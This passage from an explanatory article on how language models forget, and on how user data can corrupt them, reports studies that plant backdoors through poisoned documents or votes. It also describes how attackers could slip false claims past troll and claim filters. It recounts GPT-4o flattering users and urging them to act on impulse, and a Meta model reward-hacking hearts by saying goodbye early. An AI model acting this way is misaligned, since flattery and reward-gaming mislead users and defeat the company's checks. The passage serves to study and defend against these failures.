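Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first 150 steps had mostly undone the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They call this spurious forgetting. They saw similar reversals on a benchmark of eight more realistic tasks, where accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered during later training. Users get the wrong answer whether the model has lost the knowledge or only the ability to apply it. But if the knowledge remains, the company may be able to restore the old performance with a short round of retraining, without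 teaching every fact again.

A lost ability does not stay easy to recover indefinitely. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then continued in English only. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. Its internal vectors still differed between a coherent French sentence and one with its words shuffled, and when the researchers returned French to the training data, the model recovered it immediately. After about 100 steps this difference began to fade, and the model relearned French much less readily.

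Researchers used an artificial grammar to measure how each kind of loss depends on the learning rate. The model stops using the old rules because successive training steps push its weights in the same direction, so the weights move a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. The deeper loss, that of the model's internal representation of the rules, comes from random differences between batches. These differences push the weights in varying directions and partly cancel, so the distance is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps it takes for the model to stop using the old rules, but quadruples the number it takes to lose its internal representation of them.

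The hundred-step mark applies only to this small bilingual model. Zheng and colleagues used a very low learning rate, and their model kept nearly all its recoverable knowledge for far longer. Luo, Lee and colleagues also looked for the two stages in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and found them only in some cases.

### Replay

The alternating steps in the two-weight model were a simple form of replay. In the experiment with invented people, training on the new people alone left the model with 11 per cent accuracy on the original ones. Replaying 20 per cent of the old data raised this to 77 per cent, and replaying 50 per cent raised it to 81 per cent. The model learned the new people almost perfectly in both cases.

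Besides the extra computation, the trainer has to store material from every task the model should remember. This is harder for anyone adapting another company's open model, because the original training data are usually secret.

A language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model write text before its update and used that text for replay. They minimised

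total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on replayed text

where λ sets the strength of the protection. For the replay loss, they used the KL divergence between the original and updated models. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge. Replay with the KL penalty almost entirely prevented the loss.

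The choice of replay loss affected how much the model forgot. When the researchers replayed text from another model's training data using ordinary next-word prediction, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest this happened because the model also had to learn the unfamiliar text. The same text worked well with the KL penalty, because that loss only penalizes changes in the model's predictions.

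Replay can save time overall. Without it, a trainer can reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate, but training then takes many more steps. In experiments on small English models learning Spanish, Marek and colleagues found that replay let them use a high learning rate without too much forgetting, so they reached the same result sooner.

Self-generated replay did much worse in the experiment with invented people. Zheng and colleagues tried an older version, which trains on the generated questions and answers as if they were real, and accuracy on the original people reached only 19 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of the generated examples passed checks for format, duplication and agreement with the real data. Training on a model's own text may therefore preserve a broad ability, such as answering science questions, better than a long list of separate facts. A company that has trained a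 model on thousands of corrections would be wise to keep the correction data.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) avoids replaying old examples by protecting the weights that the old task needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed minimising

loss on new task + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

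Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The trainer computes Fᵢ from the gradients on old examples, and it measures how sharply the model's predictions change when the weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights with a larger Fᵢ.

In the two-weight model, the old input (1, 0) uses only the first weight, so F = (1, 0). The penalty therefore holds w₁ near 1 and leaves w₂ free. With this penalty, training on the new example alone leads to (1, −4/3), which gets both answers right. An equal penalty on both weights does much worse. With λ = 1, it leads to (0.68, −0.24), which gives 0.68 for the old answer and 0.4 for the new one.

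Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on ten Atari video games in sequence, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. The network learned to play several games with EWC. Without it, the network never learned more than one at a time, and its total score across the ten games stayed below 1.

The method requires the trainer to store two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. It also treats each weight separately, although a network's answers often depend on combinations of weights. In the experiment with invented people, the best EWC setting raised accuracy on the original people only from 11 to 13 per cent. Zheng and colleagues found that EWC's importance estimates did not single out the lower layers, where much of the damage began. When they froze those layers instead, accuracy rose to 44 per cent, still well below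 the result with replay.

### What a LoRA adapter saves and costs

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured how well a LoRA adapter protects old abilities and how much new learning it gives up. They trained either all the weights of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, or only an adapter, on code and mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, and others used a smaller collection of questions and answers.

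The table compares full training with the widest adapter tested (width 256). The new-skill columns give each method's best score on programming or school mathematics problems. The old-ability columns give the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, taken at or near the end of training.

| Training material | New skill, full training | New skill, LoRA | Old abilities, full training | Old abilities, LoRA |
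|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, ordinary text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, ordinary text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

On ordinary code text, LoRA kept more of the old abilities than full training did, but it needed 20 billion tokens to learn roughly what full training had learned from 4 billion. On mathematical text, it scored nine points lower than full training on the new skill and kept almost no more of the old abilities. Its best result was on questions and answers about code, where it matched full training and forgot less. Narrower adapters generally learned less and forgot less, so a trainer can adjust the width to balance learning against forgetting.

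Biderman and colleagues also found that an adapter can fall short because full training makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter allows. This limit matters when teaching a model a whole programming language, but probably much less when correcting a few answers.

LoRA does not always forget less than full training. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more. But they used the same low learning rate for every method, and Biderman and colleagues found LoRA very sensitive to that setting, so the result may be due more to the learning rate than to LoRA itself.

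### Has scale solved the problem?

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field spent too long on forgetting. Developers train large language models in stages, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with very different data. Lampinen reasons that these models would not work if every stage destroyed what they had already learned.

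His explanation begins with size. Older studies often used networks with only a few layers, and wider networks forget less, partly because the gradients of different tasks overlap less. This is plausible geometrically, since two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Gradients are not random, but a larger model has more ways to learn one thing without disturbing another.

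Pretraining is the other part of the explanation, because a pretrained model forgets less than one that starts from random weights, and the advantage grows with model size. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when Hetherington trained a network on a large body of similar items before giving it new ones in sequence. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of research from that period, presents this as a way of eliminating interference. Lampinen claims only that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced such problems, "even if they have not eliminated them entirely". He thinks the larger remaining weakness is that models don't use what they have learned to learn the next thing faster.

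The success of commercial training doesn't show how much a model forgets, because gains in one area can hide losses in another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. Across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, much less than earlier continual-learning studies had reported. Larger models generally forgot less. Losses were heavier on questions about culture, even where mathematics and logic improved a great deal.

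Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, including Lampinen, tested the proposed mechanism directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted examples of an artificial comparison task every 100 batches. Larger models kept more of what they had learned between insertions. The researchers also measured the overlap between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the inserted task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The overlap averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely from batch to batch, and less than 0.0001 in a model with 1 billion. The measurements covered only selected neurons in one layer and one simple task, so they support the mechanism but don't show that it accounts for everything a large model remembers.

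Size protects a model from forgetting only if the model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, mostly English, and then taught it Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model of the same size with far less pretraining could learn Spanish and keep its English. Among models that performed equally well before the update, larger ones forgot less, but replay made a bigger difference than size. Companies often train small commercial models on enormous amounts of text to make them cheap to run, so a small model that performs as well as a larger one may have less room for corrections.

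A bigger model can still lose old abilities when an update is large. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and a Mistral model, on school mathematics problems, using settings from gentle to aggressive. They then measured how helpful the models' other answers remained. Helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. The larger models stayed more helpful, but at a divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in all of them.

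All three sets of 2026 measurements support Lampinen's view that larger models forget less, and suggest that the opposite trend in BLOOMZ came largely from the exam's floor. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence about pretraining, in models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. But the remaining losses can be serious. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, self-distillation halved a model's score on unchanged facts in three updates.

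Most of these studies examined only one or a few further stages of training. A company that retrains on corrections every week will go through far more stages in a year. If the slow drift that Luo, Lee and colleagues measured also occurs in large models, a series of updates could erode knowledge that the company later wants to recover, even if each update passes its tests.

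## Users who teach falsehoods on purpose

In the cases so far, the trainer chose the new material and wanted the model to learn it. When a company trains a model on what its users write, or on how they vote, some users try to teach the model something false or offensive. Researchers call this data poisoning. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch, although much of what Tay posted may not have come from learning.

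### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft removed it within 24 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* entry. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

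Microsoft gave only a brief explanation. It first called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Fortune by Ingram, 2016). A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised. The company described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as quoted in the BBC's *Tay* report. Microsoft also admitted a critical oversight, but did not identify the weakness the attackers had used.

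If a user told Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat after them, it posted whatever they wrote next. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine Reason on the day Microsoft withdrew Tay, distinguished this function from Tay's ability to learn from conversations. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the events from tweets and from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users there had been trying to provoke Tay for almost six hours, more or less at random, when someone stumbled on the repeat function. Five minutes later, another user posted instructions for it.

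The blogger first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, then withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it. Tay did produce some offensive replies without dictation. In the one example the blogger could confirm, Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais with a muddled sentence about Hitler and atheism, which could easily have come from its original training text. But according to PromptRiskDB, a later online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attackers used the repeat function to skew the data Tay learned from, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. None of these accounts shows how Tay learned or whether its weights changed that day.

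Tay is therefore good evidence that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, but only weak evidence of what happens when a company trains on their messages. The blogger quotes a smaller case that is more informative about such training. The developer of a hobby chatbot found that it had turned racist a day or two after activation, and used the logs to trace most of this to a single user. The developer left it running, and after several months of other conversations it made racist remarks much less often but had not stopped.

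### Poisoning a model with votes

Attackers seem to have much less control over what a model learns when a company trains it on votes. The user chooses the prompt and votes on the answer, but the model writes the answer, so a vote can only strengthen something the model has already produced. The company also collects votes from many other people.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that these restrictions protect a model less than one might expect. They studied an attacker with an ordinary account who controls only prompts and votes. If the company later applies preference tuning to those votes, the attacker can plant false claims or bad habits in the model that affect every user.

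Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers tuned it on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback. One planted claim was that a fictional animal, the "wag", exists. The researchers then had the model choose between a false statement like this and a correct one, so guessing would pick the false one 50 per cent of the time. The model picked it 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts.

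The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam stayed at around 60 per cent, so a company that relied on such a benchmark would not have noticed the problem.

In a second test, the researchers planted false but plausible financial news. The original model already chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time, because small models answer such questions unreliably. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the figure rose to about 81 per cent. When the researchers used only 100 poisoned examples and added 10,000 clean ones, it was still 73 per cent.

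The attack on facts was far weaker when the model had to write its own answer than when it chose between two statements, a choice people seldom give a chatbot. When up to 40 per cent of a collection of 1,000 to 5,000 examples was poisoned, the model went back to what it had said before the attack. Hillel and colleagues had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples before the planted content appeared in even 16 per cent of open-ended answers, and no single user is likely to supply half of a company's feedback.

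Bad programming habits were much easier to plant. The researchers rewarded code that skips a standard security check, which confirms that a program has reached the genuine website. After tuning on the usual 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model left out the check in 60 per cent of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write both versions of the code, so the votes only had to change which one it was more likely to write, whereas a new fact has to displace an existing answer.

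These results come from a tuning method that uses separate upvotes and downvotes. When the researchers switched to one that compares pairs of answers, the model chose the planted claim in about 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 5 per cent of open-ended ones. They call the effects comparable, but 11 per cent is far below the earlier 51 per cent. They also used simulated feedback and small open models, and a commercial company may have filters that they could not test.

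### Why honest votes don't dilute a lie

Even 10,000 honest examples may not drown out 100 dishonest ones. Suppose a trainer goes through the data once, in batches of 100, and each gradient step follows the average of its batch. Each example then contributes one hundredth of a step, however large the dataset is. If the 100 dishonest examples all push the weights in the same direction, together they contribute one full step towards the falsehood.

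With 1,000 honest examples, the trainer takes 11 steps, and each batch contains about nine poisoned examples. With 10,000, the trainer takes 101 steps, and each batch contains about one. The total push towards the lie is the same in both cases, because the extra honest examples add steps without removing any poisoned examples.

Honest examples can cancel the lie only if they push against it. Most of them concern something else, such as a recipe or a contract, and their gradients are nearly at right angles to the one that teaches the lie. Each may still move the answer slightly, but some move it one way and some the other. The total is roughly

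poisoned examples × push of each ± typical push of an honest example × √(honest examples)

If a poisoned example pushes by 1 unit and a typical honest one by 0.1, then 100 poisoned examples contribute 100 units. The 10,000 honest examples push in both directions and mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 units one way or the other. These totals are approximate because each new example pushes less once the model has become more likely to repeat the lie. Hillel and colleagues propose this account as a hypothesis to explain their results, and it fits the false-news test well.

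It also identifies the subjects most at risk, which are those that few users ask about. If a rival of Halvern votes for false answers about Halvern's lifts, the only opposing votes come from honest users who ask about the same lifts, and there may be none. A lie about a famous company would draw more opposing votes.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same dependence on the number of poisoned documents in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this study, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

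The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, this time to make it switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses up many examples in one step. The number of poisoned examples also mattered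 most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing requests after a trigger. Continued training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but slowly and at varying rates.

These attackers had more freedom than a user with a vote, because they wrote the poisoned documents themselves. Their task was also easier because a trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean data offer no examples that contradict it. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to planted facts or votes. But in those cases too, a fixed amount of poison does not seem to become harmless as the clean data grow. If a company limits each user to a small percentage of its training data, the number of examples each user can contribute grows with the dataset. A cap on the number of examples would be safer, as long as one person can't open hundreds of accounts.

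### Telling helpful users from trolls

Meta faced this problem when it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) planned to improve the model on its conversations with the public, but in successive large batches and never during a conversation, which gives the company time to remove bad material first. In a sample of the conversations, paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those to be rude or inappropriate.

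In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of filtering out trolls. They trained a small program to recognise unsafe messages, using examples that simulated users had labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time.

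The simplest filter checks one example at a time. It divides the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. If the prediction disagrees with the user's label, the filter removes the example. A second filter counts the disagreements for each user and removes everything contributed by users whose count exceeds a threshold. A third combines the two by removing the worst users and then the suspicious examples from the rest.

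The table shows the final program's error rate on clean test data. Safe and unsafe messages count equally in the scoring, so guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent. The last column covers users whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. These users submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe.

| Filter | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
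|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls because they tend to mislabel repeatedly. One odd label could be a mistake, but a user with eight odd labels out of ten probably isn't helping. Removing users entirely worked less well by itself, since even trolls supply some correct labels. The combined filter caught 83 per cent of the troll examples, but it was still wasteful, because these made up only 54 per cent of what it removed.

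A softer version gives each message a score that mixes its own trustworthiness with the average for the user's other messages:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Suppose α is 0.5 and a borderline message has a trust value of 0.6. The message scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2, in which case the filter may remove it. Ju and colleagues tested this filter on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, and it identified bad messages more accurately than a filter that scored each message separately.

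When the trolls were gaslighters, none of the filters did better than using no filter, and most did considerably worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier couldn't learn the right answer because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same difficult kind. Someone planting a claim about an obscure company exploits a similar gap, because few honest users have voted on the subject. The attacker could also keep a good average by voting sensibly on everything else, or use a new account for each vote. A filter that looks for unusual users also would not flag honest users when many of them reward the same mistake.

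The simulated tests used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and a single round of training. Ju and colleagues did not study whether the errors that slip through would accumulate over repeated rounds of training on user messages.

### Checking a claim before learning it

Another approach is to judge the claim instead of the user's record. Metales and Grabenheinrich, whose experiments with invented facts appeared earlier, built a system that decides whether to train each claim into a LoRA adapter. They tested it on a stream of true facts about invented people mixed with lies, some about those people and others contradicting facts the model had already learned. Lies made up 30 per cent of the stream in most tests. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3 billion weights.

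Several recent methods for continual learning select the text with the highest average loss per token. This avoids training on what the model already predicts, but it is a poor defence against lies, because the model gives a lie about a known fact a low probability and therefore a high loss. A learner that selected high-loss claims absorbed 99 to 100 per cent of the lies about known facts, and 68 to 86 per cent of those about invented people. Choosing the same number of claims at random let in a similar share of lies overall, but the model absorbed fewer of those about known facts (89 per cent).

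The researchers had expected a regression test to be their main protection. After each group of up to 16 claims, the system checked the model on unrelated facts and undid the update if the model had become noticeably worse. This test doesn't detect lies, and undoing an update also discarded the true claims in it. In a run where a simulated judge approved claims with 70 per cent accuracy, adding the test reduced lies from 15.3 to 14.7 per cent of what the model learned, but it also reduced the share of true new facts the model learned from 67 to 40 per cent. The researchers didn't try testing facts closely related to each claim, which might work better.

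The judge, a separate program that must approve a claim before the system trains on it, was more useful. With simulated judges of varying accuracy, the model absorbed nearly every lie the judge had approved and very few others. The judge's accuracy therefore limits how safe the system can be. Metales and Grabenheinrich then used two real language models as judges and gave them a trusted source for about half of the claims. The table shows the percentage of each kind of claim that these judges accepted.

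| Claim | phi4 (14 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| True new fact, with source | 99 | 65 |
| True new fact, no source | 0 | 0 |
| True update of a known fact, with source | 30 | 40 |
| True update of a known fact, no source | 4 | 1 |

Both judges let few lies through, but they did so by rejecting almost everything they could not check. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaved similarly in a separate test without updates, approving about 1 per cent of the lies and rejecting nearly all the true claims that had no source. More worryingly, the two judges rejected most of the updates that came with a source, even though their instructions stated that any source they received was correct, because the source contradicted what they had learned in training. All three models were well behind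 the best of late 2026, and more capable judges may well follow the source more faithfully.

### Why a lie and an update look alike

The researchers also tried to use the learning model's own knowledge as a filter. They compared the surprise of a claim with the surprise of the answer the original model would have given:

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

The system held back any claim with a gap of 6 or more, meaning the model gave the claim a per-token probability at least 400 times lower than that of its own answer.

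Suppose a model is asked who runs Halvern, and each name is one token. The model gives Ruth Adler a probability of 0.9, which is a surprise of 0.1. A helpful user reports that Tomas Berg has taken over. The model gives Berg a probability of 0.0001, so the surprise is 9.2 and the gap is 9.1. A troll reports that the new chief executive is Jonas Falk, who has never worked there. If the model also gives Falk a probability of 0.0001, the gap is again 9.1.

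The difference between these two claims lies in a decision that Halvern's board made after the model was trained, so the model has no information about it. The gap depends only on the wording of the claim and the old weights, and neither contains any trace of that decision. A more elaborate calculation from the same two inputs could detect that a claim contradicts what the model learned in training, or that a name is implausible, but it could not determine who got the job.

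In the experiment, the filter barely distinguished lies about known facts from legitimate updates, holding back 77 per cent of the lies and 75 per cent of the updates. In random pairs of one lie and one update, the lie had the larger gap 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The filter was much better at separating lies about known facts from true facts about unfamiliar people, ordering 78 to 83 per cent of such pairs correctly. But it did no better than chance on lies about the unfamiliar people themselves, because the model had no earlier belief for those lies to contradict. An attacker with a copy of the model could also compute the gap in advance and submit only lies that would pass the filter.

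A filter of this kind is most likely to reject a correction when the model is confident in its mistake. If the original training data were wrong about Halvern, the model would keep the error no matter how many users corrected it.

Telling Berg from Falk requires evidence from outside the model. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore let the system learn a contradictory claim without the judge's approval if a trusted source stated the same thing. In a test with a simulated judge that was right 90 per cent of the time, the model learned 98 per cent of legitimate updates when every claim had a source and 62 per cent when half did, up from 24 per cent without this change. It learned no lies this way, but only because the researchers had assumed that attackers could not plant sources.

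They then dropped the assumption. When attackers planted matching sources for 10 per cent of the lies about known facts, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. With planted sources for 30 per cent, it rose to 65, more than the 41 when the system relied on the judge alone. Outdated sources let in no lies, but when 30 per cent of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old answer, the share of updates the model learned fell from 63 to 48 per cent.

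For claims without a trusted source, the researchers propose waiting for independent confirmation, but they have not yet tested this approach. The company would keep a new claim in a separate, erasable memory and add it to the model's weights only after enough people had reported it independently. The researchers borrow this standard from the study of hadith, reports about Muhammad's words and deeds. Scholars of hadith give special weight to a report passed down through so many separate chains of narrators that collusion is implausible. Under this standard, ten copies of one press release would count as one report. The first user to report Berg's appointment would have to wait for others to confirm it, and the company would still need a way to detect a troll using ten accounts to pose as ten customers.

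## Users who reward agreement: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even if a company blocked every troll, its model could still learn the wrong things from users, because honest people also reward answers that merely please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the model began flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI traced this fault, which researchers call sycophancy, partly to feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

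### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of someone for coming off their medication. Screenshots can't show how common such replies were, but OpenAI confirmed that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

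Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery quickly because it required no new training. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the weights, and this took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

The restored version, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (VentureBeat, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the restored version was one of those updates. Restoring a checkpoint undoes every change made after it. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

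### How a second reward can reverse a choice

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if each change looks harmless when tested separately. A user asks about a plan for a cafe that serves soggy cereal, and the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one. The main reward is 0.8 for the honest answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. Users would give a thumbs-up to 40 per cent of honest answers like this and 90 per cent of flattering ones, and the company adds 0.3 times this rate to the score. Another change, a reward for a warm tone, adds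 0.1 to the flattering answer and nothing to the honest one.

| Rewards in use (invented figures) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward and thumbs | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Main reward and warmth | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Training makes the honest answer more likely until the company combines both changes. After that, it makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the main reward still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin as before.

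A lead of 0.05 may seem too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed reinforcement learning with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. If there are only two possible answers, their formula for the fully trained model becomes

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(lead / c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally flatters 10 per cent of the time. With c at 0.1, the rate rises to about 15 per cent, and with c at 0.02 it reaches 58 per cent. A model that almost never flattered before the update would change much less, because the formula multiplies odds that are close to zero.

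Shapira and colleagues then measured how often agreement scores higher than correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the replies with several public reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. When they had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. Preference data therefore reward correction more often than agreement, but the exceptions are common enough to cause harm.

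The researchers conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.05 would cancel the lead and keep flattery at 10 per cent. To apply the penalty, a company needs a program that recognises both the user's mistake and the model's agreement with it. A model in training may learn to exploit that program's errors.

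### Why the checks missed it

The results of OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. So did those of its A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested several candidates this way, and users preferred the one that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

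The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-up would tend to do well on it whether or not its answers were better. A test for sycophancy might have revealed the problem, and Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI had none in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour.

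Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI reports that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because the users in the A/B test liked it, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

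If those users liked HH, the public outcry needs explaining. The loudest critics may not have been typical users. People may also enjoy flattering answers at first but tire of them over time. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which supports the second explanation.

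### What a model learns from approval

Meta has published a more detailed experiment on its own users. People who use its chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and do so for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on 1 million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, but the weight on predicted hearts varied. Each version answered at least 1 million prompts from the public.

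| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations before users had finished, sometimes saying goodbye in every reply. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so this part of the reward would not have discouraged false answers written in a cheerful tone.

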